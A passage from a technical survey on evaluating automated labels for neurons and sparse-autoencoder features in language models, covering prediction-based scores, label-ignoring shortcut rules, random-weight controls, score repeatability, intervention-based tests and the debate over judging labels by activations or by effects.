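| Correlation | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Accuracy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Balanced accuracy | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

Accuracy hardly changes because nearly all inputs neither match the label nor activate the unit. Balanced accuracy is noticeably lower for the narrow label but not for the broad one. Half the inputs that match the broad label don't activate the unit, but inactive inputs outnumber active ones 999 to 1, so 99.9% of inactive inputs still don't match the label.

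Oikarinen and colleagues ran both tests on real units from vision and language models and on simulated units. A metric passed if its score fell by more than 0.001 for over 90% of the units in every test. Five of the 18 metrics passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and the area under the precision-recall curve. When they added false matches to the labels of real units, balanced accuracy fell for only 54% of the units and AUROC for 59%. Detection, surprisal and embedding scores are usually computed as balanced accuracy or AUROC.

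The metrics fail mainly because the units fire rarely. For units that fire on more than a tenth of inputs, every metric except recall detected the extra matches. SAE features, which researchers now label most, fire far less often, so the failing metrics are least suitable for them.

Correlation passes only if the test inputs are a representative sample. It detected the extra matches for 60% of real units when the inputs were the usual mix of strongly activating and random ones, compared with 99.9% when the sample was random. This supports the earlier explanation of why labels with high simulation scores have poor precision.

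Another test of the metrics used units whose correct label is known, such as those in the final layer of an image classifier. Each metric scored every pairing of a unit with a label, and the test measured how well those scores ranked the correct pairings above the rest, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0. Correlation averaged 0.88 on a fair sample and 0.66 on the mixed one. F1 averaged 0.81 and balanced accuracy 0.80. Balanced accuracy probably did well here because most of the wrong labels named an unrelated concept, which is much easier to reject than a label that is slightly too broad.

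Passing both tests is a minimum requirement. Both depend on knowing which inputs match the label, but a language model or a person has to judge this and sometimes gets it wrong.

### What human ratings measure

Human ratings, like automatic scores, can be high for a wrong label, because raters usually see only the inputs that activate a unit most strongly and judge whether the label fits them. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that this measures only recall, and only for the strongest activations. Raters would therefore give the label "the word stop" full marks.

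Their alternative is to have people judge inputs from the whole dataset, then compute the correlation between those judgments and the neuron's activations. Doing this directly is expensive. For the image models they study, having three people check every image in the dataset against one label would cost about $600.

Relying on raters would also be inaccurate, because they were wrong 13% of the time in a small trial. If one image in 1,000 shows a lizard, a single rater with that error rate would report lizards in about 130 of the other 999. A majority vote among three raters would still wrongly report lizards in about 46.

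The researchers reduce the cost by showing raters more of the images that affect the correlation most. These are mainly images that activate the neuron strongly and that an inexpensive image model predicts will match the label. They then weight each image to correct for this uneven sampling. This gives similar accuracy with about a thirtieth of the ratings.

To account for the errors, they use Bayes' rule to combine the ratings with a prior probability that the image matches. With a prior of 1% and the 13% error rate, a match is 75% likely if all three votes are "yes", but only 6% likely if two are. A simple majority vote would count both cases as matches. Together, the two changes reduce the estimated cost of their full study from $108,000 to about $720.

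The study compared labelling methods for two vision models, and the linear explanations that Oikarinen and Weng had introduced performed best. It doesn't show how well labels for language models would do. But the objection to rating only the strongest examples applies equally to text. High ratings from people therefore don't confirm a high simulation score, because both tend to miss the same error.

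### Rules that never read the label

Chen checked whether the way test items are built gives clues to the right answer. Neuronpedia stores fuzzing results for features of GPT-2 small. In fuzzing, the scorer judges marked tokens.

Most of the activating examples are 17 tokens long and cut so that the strongest activation falls on the central token. The software marks the most active tokens, so the marks nearly always include the central one. In inactive examples, it marks tokens picked by a random number generator that restarts from the same point each time. For a given feature, the marks therefore fall in the same positions in every inactive example, and they almost never include the central token.

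A scorer can therefore pass the test without reading the label or the text, by answering "yes" whenever the central token is marked. Chen applied this rule to 1,001 stored test runs for 500 randomly chosen features. Its balanced accuracy was 0.979, while language models that had read the labels averaged 0.838 on the same items. Another rule counts the marks, since inactive examples have 3.6 on average and activating examples have 1.9. The table compares these and similar rules with language-model scorers, using balanced accuracy for fuzzing and correlation for simulation.

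| Test | Rule that ignores the label | Score of the rule | Score of the language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, GPT-2 small | "Yes" if the central token is marked | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Fuzzing, GPT-2 small | Count the marks | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Fuzzing, Gemma 2 2B | Count the marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| Simulation, GPT-2 XL neurons | Predict activity throughout the first five passages | 0.227 | 0.160 |

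The result for the central token assumes that Chen identified the marked tokens correctly. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the scoring software's code and had to infer which version the site had used. If the random number generator started from a different number, the marks on the inactive examples would be in different places.

Chen therefore also calculated what would happen if those marks were placed at random. With 3.6 marks spread over 17 tokens, the central token would be marked in about a fifth of the inactive examples, and the rule would get those wrong. Its balanced accuracy would drop to 0.880, and it would beat the language models on 523 of the 1,001 runs, which is too close to half to show a real advantage. The rule that counts marks doesn't depend on where they are, so its result of 0.969 is more reliable.

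Other software leaves different clues. Neuronpedia's newer tests for Gemma use longer examples in which the strongest activation can be anywhere, and the central-token rule does little better than chance on them (0.552). The number of marks still reveals the correct answer, although this result covers only 12 features. EleutherAI's current software no longer centres the examples by default, but it marks one particular position in every inactive example. Answering "yes" unless that position is marked gives a balanced accuracy of 0.978. When Chen ran this software, it also showed the explainer 10 of each feature's 50 test examples before the test.

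The rule in the last row of the table exploits the order of OpenAI's published test data, which lists the five strongly activating passages first. GPT-4 didn't see this order, so it can't have used it. The rule does show how much of a simulation score can come from telling strongly activating passages from random ones, without knowing which tokens matter. Chen separates the two by writing the correlation as

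$$r = r_w\sqrt{(1-s)(1-\hat s)} + r_b\sqrt{s\,\hat s}$$

Here *r<sub>w</sub>* is the correlation between real and predicted activations within passages, *r<sub>b</sub>* is the correlation between their passage averages, *s* is the share of the variation in the real activations that lies between passages, and *ŝ* is the same share for the predictions. If the predictions are the same for every token in a passage, *ŝ* is 1, so the first term is zero and the score can't exceed the square root of *s*.

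For the 400 GPT-2 XL neurons in Chen's sample, this upper limit averaged 0.288. Someone who knew each passage's average activation, but nothing about individual tokens, would therefore score well above GPT-4's average of 0.160. GPT-4 did predict some of the variation between tokens, since its correlation within passages averaged 0.143. The overall score alone doesn't show how much of it comes from differences between passages and how much from differences between tokens within a passage.

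### Whether scorers rely on the clues

Whether the central token is marked can be a clue to the right answer, but a language model may not use it. The best evidence would come from items where this clue suggests the wrong answer, but there are only 16 for each of three scorers. In 11, the marked tokens fit the label but don't include the central one, and each scorer accepted 9 or 10. In the other five, the marked tokens don't fit the label but include the central one, and every scorer rejected all five. The scorers therefore don't seem to have relied on the central token, though 16 items are too few to be sure.

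It is less clear whether the scorers used the number of marks. They were somewhat more accurate on features for which counting marks also worked well, with a rank correlation of about 0.3. This could mean that they picked up on the number of marks, or that some features are easier to score by any method.

A model trained on stored examples can learn to predict which tokens activate a feature without using the feature's label. Chen trained a small model on these examples with labels, and it scored 0.526 on features it hadn't seen. The same kind of model trained without labels scored 0.438. On passages from ordinary text, the score of the model trained with labels fell to 0.193.

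For these passages, Chen cut web text at random points, so the strongest activation could be anywhere in the passage. The main scorer was Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities to a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. Over 49 features, its simulation score averaged 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 when Chen swapped the labels between features. The best rule based on position alone scored 0.015. Llama 3.1 8B showed a smaller gap, scoring 0.194 with real labels and 0.019 with swapped ones. Simulation scores can therefore depend heavily on the label when position gives no clue to where the feature activates most strongly.

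Swapping labels between features is a weak test of whether they are correct, because the replacement label usually describes something unrelated. If a feature responds to only a few uses of the word "stop", the label "the word stop" is wrong about most uses, but it would still score much better than a swapped label such as "legal terms". A large drop in score after swapping shows that the scorer uses the labels and that they contain relevant information, but not that they are accurate.

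The clues also may not change which features score highest. Jev's scores were higher on Neuronpedia's stored examples than on ordinary text (0.478 compared with 0.331), although the two sets also differ in length and in their share of inactive passages. The order of the features was fairly similar on both sets, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Jev's scores on the stored examples correlated less strongly (0.51) with those of a rule that always predicts activity at the centre.

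These results didn't meet the criterion Chen had set in advance for evidence that the clue reorders features. However, the test could have missed a smaller distortion, because in simulated rankings it began to detect reordering only when the clue accounted for about 60% of the mixture.

Researchers can build test data without these clues. If the number and position of the marks follow the same distribution in activating and inactive examples, no rule that uses only the marks can do better than chance. For example, researchers could copy the marks from a random activating example onto each inactive one. Chen proved that this would work but didn't build such a test. In the meantime, Chen recommends reporting each label's score alongside that of the best rule that doesn't use the label.

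### Features with random parts

Labeling features in a network that has learned nothing is another way to find out what a high score means. As Chen notes, Heap, Lawson and colleagues found in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2026) that autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights score well on the usual metrics.

The labels can still be true, because activations depend on the text even in a transformer with random weights. Each token starts with its own random vector, so an autoencoder could learn a feature that fires on "stop", and the label "the word stop" would be correct. The network still wouldn't have learned what "stop" means or when to expect it. A label can therefore score well and describe the input correctly without showing anything about what the model learned in training.

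*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* applies the same idea to the autoencoder and leaves the language model, Gemma 2 2B, unchanged. The researchers trained autoencoders in which either the encoder, which determines when each feature fires, or the decoder, which holds the features' directions, stays at or near its random starting values. For each version, GPT-4o-mini labelled 200 features, and a separate copy used each label to sort 50 passages that activate the feature from 50 that do not.

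| Version | What stays random | Accuracy of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Nothing | 0.90 on average |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Decoder directions stay close to their random start | 0.88 on average |
| Frozen encoder | Encoder directions never change | Above 0.7 for about 30% of features |

The paper presents the near-match between 0.90 and 0.88 as evidence that high label scores don't show that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. But the soft-frozen version's encoder, which determines when a feature fires, trains freely. Training could still produce features that fire on coherent sets of text, and accurate labels for them would deserve high scores. The decoder directions aren't fully random either. They must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, so up to 36% of a direction's squared length can lie outside its starting direction.

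The frozen encoder is a better control for labels because training can change only the level at which each feature starts to fire, not the pattern it responds to. Features from the frozen encoder scored much worse, so label scores depend partly on what the encoder learns. Even so, about 30% of these features scored above 0.7 on a test where guessing gives 0.5. A moderately good score for a single feature is therefore weak evidence that its pattern was learned in training.

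The controls yielded natural-sounding labels such as "terms related to measurements and quantities". Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators also found patterns in random directions of BERT about as often as in its neurons. A label can accurately describe when a random direction fires even if the model makes no particular use of that direction.

### Scoring the same feature again

A score that reflects how well a label fits its feature shouldn't change much when someone repeats the procedure. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* tests this for features of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, by changing one part of the procedure at a time. It uses four collections of text, five random draws of examples, two explainers, and three paraphrases of each label.

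They measure consistency with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The first variance measures lasting differences between features, and the second measures how much one feature's score changes between repetitions. If one feature scores 0.8 both times and another scores 0.2 both times, the ICC is 1, because all the variation is between features. If each feature scores 0.8 once and 0.2 once, knowing which feature a score belongs to doesn't help to predict it, so the ICC is zero or below (estimates from real data can be negative). By convention, values below 0.5 are poor and values above 0.75 are good.

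In the table, the first number in each cell is for Pythia and the second for Apertus.

| What changes | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of text | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Simulation and detection give similar scores to paraphrases of the same label when the test passages stay fixed, as they should, since paraphrases have the same meaning. Fuzzing scores vary much more across paraphrases. The low values for different collections of text are harder to interpret, because a feature may really behave differently in computer code and in Wikipedia articles.

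Simulation scores were almost completely unrepeatable across different draws of examples, though the draw shouldn't matter. For each draw, the researchers took 10 of a feature's 100 strongest passages, had the explainer write a new label, and scored it. The labels changed little. For one Pythia feature, all five labels were nearly identical, but their simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while the detection score was 0.65 every time. The researchers conclude that the instability comes from the passages used for testing.

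That may not be the whole explanation. Pythia's average simulation score was 0.52 in one draw and −0.12 in another. Chance differences in the passages chosen for each feature should mostly cancel out over some 200 features, so something else probably changed between the runs. The ICC counts such shifts as inconsistency within each feature. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations suggests that removing them would raise Pythia's ICC only to about 0.1, which is still poor.

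The prompt may also have added noise because it has the simulator give one number per passage, whereas the original method predicts a value for every token. If the researchers computed the scores this way, each correlation uses very few numbers, and the original method might be more repeatable. Further tests would be needed to show whether the near-zero values hold for simulation scores in general.

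Low repeatability matters most to people who use scores to select features. For simulation and detection scoring, the ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten highest in another about as much as chance would predict, or less. A researcher who picks the "best-explained" features from a single draw may be picking features that scored high by chance.

Averages over many features can be much steadier. Chanin (2026, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*) scored one autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B five times with different random seeds, using a test in which a language model predicts whether each feature fires. The average label score was 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004. For autoencoders like this one, a difference of more than about 0.016 between two single runs is unlikely to be due to chance. By that standard, the gap between 0.90 and 0.88 in the experiment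 with random parts is barely large enough to be meaningful.

Steady averages don't make the individual scores reliable, because random errors cancel out when many features are combined. Someone interested in one feature can get a similar benefit by scoring it many times. If *ρ* is the ICC of a single score and the errors are independent, the average of *k* scores has a reliability of

$$\frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

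For detection on Pythia, where *ρ* is 0.18, reaching 0.75 would take about 14 draws. But more draws can't correct an error that occurs in every draw. If the inactive passages never contain an ordinary "stop", the label "the word stop" will get the same high score in all 14 draws.

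## How a label is scored by intervening on the model

A label can predict a unit's activations without describing how the unit affects the model's output. To test whether a label describes that effect, researchers change the unit's activation while the model runs and measure how the output changes.

### Replacing real activations with predicted ones

Ablation scoring, which Bills and colleagues introduced alongside simulation scoring, uses the same predictions from GPT-4. The researchers run GPT-2 XL with the predicted activations in place of the real ones. If the label captures everything about the neuron that matters to the model, the output should stay the same. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula as

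$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{JSD}\big(m(x, n = s(x)) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{JSD}\big(m(x, n = \mu) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\big]}$$

Here *m(x)* is the model's next-token probabilities on text *x*, *s(x)* is the predicted activations of neuron *n*, and *μ* is the neuron's average activation. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, averaged over tokens, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero if they are identical. The denominator is the change in the output when the neuron is held at its average, which removes any information it carried. If that change is 0.010 and the predicted activations cause a change of 0.004, the label scores 0.6. A perfect label scores 1, and a label that does no better than the average scores 0.

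Bills and colleagues mostly used the simulation score, which takes less compute, because they found it a reasonable proxy for the ablation score. Some agreement is expected because both scores depend on the same predicted activations, but errors affect them differently. Doubling every prediction leaves the correlation unchanged, whereas inserting the doubled activations into the model could change its output a good deal. Mistakes that make no difference to the output also don't affect the ablation score.

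An ablation score tests whether a label is accurate about the activations that matter to the model's output. A high score doesn't show that the label describes the neuron's role. If the label "full stops" lets GPT-4 predict a neuron's activations exactly, the label will score 1, whatever the model uses the neuron for.

As with simulation, a label that is too broad can get a perfect score if the test passages contain no counterexamples. The score can also be unstable for a neuron with little influence on the output, because the numerator and denominator are both close to zero.

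### Swapping activations between prompts

Huang and colleagues test whether a neuron carries the concept in its label from the prompt to the model's answer. They illustrate their method with a neuron labelled "years":

1. Run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activation.
2. Run it on "The year after 2023 is", but give the neuron the activation recorded in step 1.
3. Check the answer. If the neuron carries the year, the model should answer 2001. If it still answers 2024, the neuron doesn't carry the year in a way that affects this task.

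This is called an interchange intervention. The prompt that supplies the activation is the source *s*, and the prompt that receives it is the base *b*. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs in which the swap produces the source's answer:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{\text{pairs in which the model, run on } b \text{ with the activation from } s, \text{ gives the answer to } s}{\text{all pairs}}$$

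The same method works for groups of neurons. For IIA@K, a tester ranks the neurons by how confidently a labelling method assigns them the concept, then swaps the top *K* per cent at once.

Huang and colleagues applied this method to GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL. They chose six concepts that cover about 80,000 of the labels and wrote two tasks for each concept. The table shows one of the two.

| Concept | Share of all labels | Prompt | Correct continuation |
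|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 13% | "The hiking trail stretches for 2 miles (" | "3.2" |
| Verbs | 9% | "They play piano every day, so I believe last night they also" | "played" |
| Locations | 4% | "The capital of Canada is" | "Ottawa" |
| Names of people | 1% | "Alice didn't come because" | "she" |
| Time expressions | 0.3% | "Yesterday was Wednesday, February 1st 2020. Today is" | "Thursday" |
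| Plurals | 0.1% | "We saw the trees, which" | "were" |

For each task, the experiment used at least 30 words or phrases for which GPT-2 XL gave the right answer, and 256 random pairs of prompts made from them. It swapped activations at the position of the word in the first half of the model, and at the last token of the prompt in the second half.

The experiment compared three ways of choosing neurons: by GPT-4's labels, at random, and by measured activation, which picks neurons that are highly active on the relevant words but not on the other words in the prompts. Neurons chosen by measured activation had by far the largest effect. Those chosen by label did about as well as random ones, except for numbers, where they did better than random but still far worse than those chosen by activation. On most of these tasks, using the labels to decide which neurons to edit would therefore work little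 better than picking neurons at random.

Swapping a whole layer did change the answers, especially in the first layer. There, the 20% of neurons whose activations best matched the concept (1,280 neurons in GPT-2 XL) accounted for 80% of the effect. Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron produced the source's answer.

IIA doesn't count partial effects, so single neurons may contribute more to a concept than their poor result suggests. An undated forum post, *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, reports that overwriting one neuron's activation in Gemma 2 2B raised the probability of "Sacramento" from near zero to 15.4%. That is a large effect for one neuron, but IIA would count it as a failure if another answer remained more likely.

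The comparison with random neurons is also weak for the rarer concepts. The smallest group Huang and colleagues tested was 1% of the neurons, but only 0.3% of labels mention time expressions and 0.1% mention plurals. Unless those labels are concentrated in the layers tested, most of the neurons in even the smallest group had labels about something else. Numbers, the one exception to the poor results, also has the most labels. Scarcity can't fully explain the poor results, though, because labels about verbs make up 9% of the total and still did no better than chance.

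A good label can also fail because of the choice of task. Two neurons labelled "numbers" might do different jobs, one detecting numbers and the other comparing them, and a unit-conversion task might depend on only one of them. Huang and colleagues therefore regard success on even one task as strong evidence for a label, while each failure only makes the label less credible. The model also has to solve the task reliably beforehand, which limits the method to concepts that have a simple task with a known answer.

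Interchange interventions have the advantage of inserting an activation that the neuron takes on another prompt, so the value is never extreme. The combination of activations can still be unnatural, because the swapped neuron reflects the year 2000 while the rest of the model is processing 2023.

### Reading what the model writes under an intervention

Paulo and colleagues developed an intervention score for SAE features that doesn't need a task with a right answer. They strengthen a feature while the model writes, then measure how much more likely the label seems to another language model that reads the result:

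$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{i \sim G_I(x)}\big[\log p(z \mid i)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{g \sim G(x)}\big[\log p(z \mid g)\big]\Big]$$

Here *z* is the label and *x* is a prompt. *G(x)* is the range of texts the model might normally write in response, and *G<sub>I</sub>(x)* is the range it might write under the intervention. *p* is the probability the scorer gives the label after reading a text. If the label "words about reputation" has a probability of 0.001 after normal text and 0.004 after text written under the intervention, that pair of texts contributes ln 4, or about 1.4. A label unrelated to the effect should score about zero.

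The researchers take 30 prompts for each feature and cut each one off at the first token where the feature fires. The model then generates up to eight more tokens, once normally and once with the feature's direction added to its activations. The researchers give each text to the scorer, Llama 3.1 8B, followed by a statement that the text contains "an amplified amount of", and record the probability of the label as the next words.

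The strength of the intervention has to be fixed for the scores to be comparable. A strong enough push along almost any direction could make the model repeat one word endlessly, and a label naming that word would then score very well. Paulo and colleagues define strength by how much the intervention changes the model's next-token probabilities:

$$\sigma = \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_I(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

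*D*<sub>KL</sub> is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Here *p* and *p<sub>I</sub>* are the model's next-token probabilities without and with the intervention. For each feature, the size of the intervention is adjusted until the divergence is within about 10% of a target.

Researchers tested features of Gemma 2 9B against two controls: an autoencoder with 131,072 random directions, and real features with shuffled labels. At layer 32, real features with their own labels scored higher than either control, especially under stronger interventions. Scores rose in later layers, which are closer to the output, but random features scored poorly even there. So a direction doesn't get a high score just because someone can intervene on it.

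At the same layer, features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. A poor prediction score can therefore suggest that a feature is best described by its effect, as with the feature for words about reputation, which has a detection score of only 0.6. In early layers, nearly all intervention scores were low, and the two kinds of score were only weakly related.

However, Paulo and colleagues wrote new labels for this experiment, so the results don't show whether ordinary labels describe effects correctly. They gave the explainer, also Llama 3.1 8B, ten prompts for each feature and the tokens that the intervention made more likely, and it summarised what the feature promotes. A high score shows that a label written from a feature's effects can be used to identify those effects in new text. Evaluating a label written from activating examples would require running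 the same test on that label.

The method also favours effects visible within eight tokens. A feature that makes the model plan differently or abandon a task might change little in so few tokens. The size of the change inside the model can also vary, even though the size of the change in output is fixed. A feature with a weak effect must be amplified more to reach the target, which could take it well above any activation it has on ordinary text. Its score would then describe behaviour that never occurs in normal use.

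### Removing one feature at a time

Several studies from 2026 remove single SAE features to test whether a model's output depends on them. Most use GPT-2 small and the indirect object identification task, in which the model is given a partial sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". If a feature labelled "Mary" helps the model predict that name, removing the feature should make the prediction less likely.

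*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) found features that respond to particular names in this task. It measured their effect by the difference between the two names' logits, the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities. The difference averaged 3.73 in favour of the correct name, and removing a feature for that name lowered it by about 0.7. A drop from 3.73 to 3.03 halves the odds of the correct name over the wrong one, from about 42:1 to about 21:1. The feature clearly contributes, but the model would still nearly always choose correctly. Even with fifteen of these features removed together, it was right on 98% of prompts.

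Whether a feature counts as necessary thus depends on the measure. The name feature matters when the test uses logits but hardly matters when it uses accuracy. The 98% is also weaker evidence of backup than it may appear, because the features favour different names from a pool of 16, so perhaps only one or two of the fifteen were relevant to any given prompt.

### Controlling false positives

Testing thousands of features can produce many false positives, as Enkhbayar (2025) points out in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*. The dictionary that researchers often use for one layer of GPT-2 small has 24,576 features. If none of them had any effect, testing each at the usual 5% level would still make about 1,230 appear to have one.

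*Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera, 2026) controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported features that have no effect. It compares paired runs with and without each feature and turns the results into an e-value. If the feature has no effect, its e-value is at most 1 on average, so a value of 100 or more would occur by chance no more than 1% of the time. The evidence remains valid no matter when the researcher stops collecting it.

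A procedure called e-BH then decides which features to report. With *K* candidates and a target rate of *α*, it reports the largest number *k* of features whose e-values all satisfy

$$e \ge \frac{K}{\alpha k}$$

Khera tested 89 candidates on the task with names, at a false discovery rate of 5%, and six passed. Each of the six therefore had an e-value of at least 89/(0.05 × 6), or about 297. If only one had passed, it would have needed an e-value of at least 1,780. The procedure works even if the features' results depend on one another, which they probably do when features overlap. On artificial data with known answers, it reported no false discoveries in ten runs, but it was more likely to find features with larger effects, so failing the test is weak evidence that a feature does nothing.

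Five of the six features had published labels that fit the task. This is encouraging, but the test only checks whether removing a feature matters. Someone still has to judge whether the label explains why, since a label can be relevant to a task but too broad, or describe the wrong role.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, tested features that respond to a single word, for which the right label is fairly clear. They removed each feature wherever it fired and measured the change in the logit of its word. After correction for multiple tests, the logit fell significantly more for these features than for others in the same layer with similar activation strengths in 178 of 208 layers, across seven combinations of model and autoencoder.

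These layer-level results don't show that every feature in a layer with a significant result is necessary. The effects were also often small. For features that respond to ordinary nouns, the average fall was 0.063, which lowers the odds of the word by about 6% if nothing else changes. For numbers, it was 0.522, or about 41%. The measure may also miss a feature's main effect. A feature that fires on "stop" might help the model predict what follows "stop", but the test measures only whether the model becomes less likely to write "stop" next.

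### When removing a feature changes nothing

A feature can matter even if removing it has no visible effect, because other features may carry the same information. Cho and colleagues checked this by reading the word's rank among all possible tokens directly from the layer where they had removed the feature. In the LlamaScope autoencoders, the rank stayed within about twice its original value for 96% to 98% of features. In the GemmaScope autoencoders for Gemma 2, the figure was 62% to 71%. The two sets were trained on different models, so we can't attribute the gap to the autoencoders alone. Still, the same label could pass a necessity test with one autoencoder and fail with another.

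*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) describes a label that suggested a convincing but unsupported explanation. On the task with names, GPT-2 small failed on 42 of 45 prompts in which someone hands over "the keys", but on only 19 of 255 others. The feature most strongly associated with failure had a label about cryptographic keys, and the label's average score was 96 out of 100. The unsupported explanation was that the model had confused door keys with encryption keys and that this interfered with its choice of name.

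Removing the feature lowered the number of correct answers on the 45 prompts from three to two. If the feature alone had caused the failures, the number should have risen sharply. Nine other features were almost as strongly associated with failure, so some of them may have carried the same information about "keys" and kept causing failures. The experiment rules out the feature as the only cause but doesn't prove that it plays no part. The finding was also unstable, since the feature had the strongest association with failure in only one of five versions of the test.

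Some features can steer a concept that they never fire on. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) shows this in a small artificial model that stores two concepts as opposite ends of one direction. An autoencoder feature along that direction can't have a negative activation, so it fires for only one of the concepts. Removing the feature has no effect on text about the other concept, because its activation there is already zero. But pushing the model's activations backwards along the direction strengthens the other concept. A necessity test would therefore miss this way of controlling the concept. It is unclear how common this is in full-sized language models.

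The value that replaces the activation matters too. Setting a feature to zero is fairly natural, because SAE features are zero on most text. For neurons and larger components, researchers often use an average instead, which depends on the text they average over. The forum discussion *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* gives an example from the task with names. Setting components to zero tests both how the model predicts that a name should come next and how it selects which name. Replacing them with their average over similar prompts tests only the selection, because the average preserves the information that a name should come next.

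### Predicting the size and direction of an effect

Even an accurate description of when a feature fires may not show whether removing it will help or hurt the model's performance. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) give an example in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, in which Gemma 2 9B has to complete "In Turkey, people commonly speak". They ranked features by how well each feature's activations tracked the model's success on such prompts. Removing the top feature barely changed the answer. Removing the 23rd raised the probability of "Turkish" from 0.349 to 0.403, so that feature had been making the correct answer less likely.

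Activations can't show whether the model uses a feature. If two features always have the same activation but the model uses only one of them, any measure based on activations and outputs will treat them alike, even though removing the unused one wouldn't change the output.

Guo and colleagues estimate effects from the model's gradient, which measures how the output would respond to a very small change in each activation. This takes one backward pass per prompt, so it needs much less compute than removing features one by one. When removing a feature had any effect, the gradient estimate matched its direction in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for estimates from a linear fit between activations and outputs. The linear fit scored low partly because it used only the last token of the prompt and so often predicted no change, which counted as wrong.

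The gradient estimate is reliable only for moderate changes. When Guo and colleagues pushed a feature by about its maximum observed activation, the estimate nearly always had the right direction. At five times that amount, the real effect differed from the estimate by more than half for most features. By comparison, Templeton and colleagues used ten times the maximum for the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

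The direction of an effect can also depend on the strength of the intervention. *Do we need sparsity afterall?* describes a neuron in Gemma 2 2B for which small increases in activation favoured the answer "Austin" over "the" by 0.1 to 0.15 logits. Removing the neuron's activation sharply reduced that preference, and so did a large change in either direction. A label such as "promotes Austin" would be wrong for the large increases, so a claim about a unit's effect needs to state the range of activations it covers.

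## Whether to judge labels by prediction or by intervention

A label can correctly describe when a unit fires but be wrong about what happens when someone changes the unit. Researchers disagree about whether such a label is unfaithful. Some would judge labels by how well they predict activations, and others by how well they predict the results of interventions. A third view is that each unit needs one label for its inputs and another for its effects.

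### The case for prediction

An explainer usually sees only text that activates the unit, so its label "days of the week" most naturally means that the unit fires on days of the week. OpenAI stated that its labels don't describe a neuron's effect on the output. On this view, an intervention on the unit can't refute the label by failing to change what the model outputs about days of the week, because the label describes only what activates the unit.

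Some uses of a label require only that it correctly describe when the feature fires. Someone who flags transcripts in which a "deception" feature is unusually active is using the feature as a detector. It can be a good detector even if removing it would not change the model's behavior, for example because other features carry the same information.

Prediction tests also measure the model in its normal state, whereas an intervention can create combinations of activations that no text would produce. Prediction tests require less compute too, because a single pass over a corpus records the activations of every feature, while an intervention test needs separate runs of the model for each feature.

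People rarely read a label only as a prediction of when a feature activates. A Neuronpedia user who searches for "deception" may well hope to control deception as well as detect it.

### The case for intervention

If people use labels to edit a model or explain its behaviour, a label for a concept that the model encodes but doesn't use misleads them. Suppose a developer removes a feature labelled "deception" to make a model more honest. If the model relies on other features when it deceives, the edit will do nothing, and the developer may wrongly believe the problem is solved. Huang and colleagues found that for most concepts, using GPT-4's labels to choose which neurons to edit worked little better than choosing at random.

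Paulo and colleagues add that some features are easier to describe by their effects than by the text that activates them. Their "reputation" feature fires where the next words are likely to be about reputation. An explainer can describe the effect if it recognizes that the words the feature promotes are about reputation. Describing the activating text is harder because the explainer would have to infer, much as the model does, what many different sentences are leading up to. That inference may get harder as models become more capable, while describing effects may stay easy.

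A reader would learn more from the label "promotes words about reputation" than from "text likely to continue with a word about reputation." A defender of prediction could answer that the second is a good label for inputs, but a scorer could apply it only by predicting how the text continues.

### Why activations don't settle effects

The dispute would matter less if a label that predicted activations well also reliably predicted the effects of interventions. Guo and colleagues prove that observed activations don't in general determine an intervention's effect. They study scores for choosing features, such as the correlation between a feature's activation and the model's success on a task, rather than written labels.

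The proof builds on a simple problem: if two features always have the same activation, the observations can't show which of them the model uses. Let *F(x)* be the model's output when its activations are *x*, and let *V* be the set of directions in which the activations vary on the observed text. Choose a direction *ζ* perpendicular to all of *V* and any observed activation *x*<sub>1</sub>, and define

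$$F_\zeta(x) = F(x) + \zeta \cdot (x - x_1)$$

The added term is always zero on the observed text, so a model with output *F<sub>ζ</sub>* would give the same outputs as the original there. But pushing the activations by *u* changes its output by an extra *u · ζ*. If *u* points even partly outside *V*, this extra can have any size and either sign, depending on *ζ*. A score computed only from observed activations and outputs is the same for both models, so it can't determine the effect of the push.

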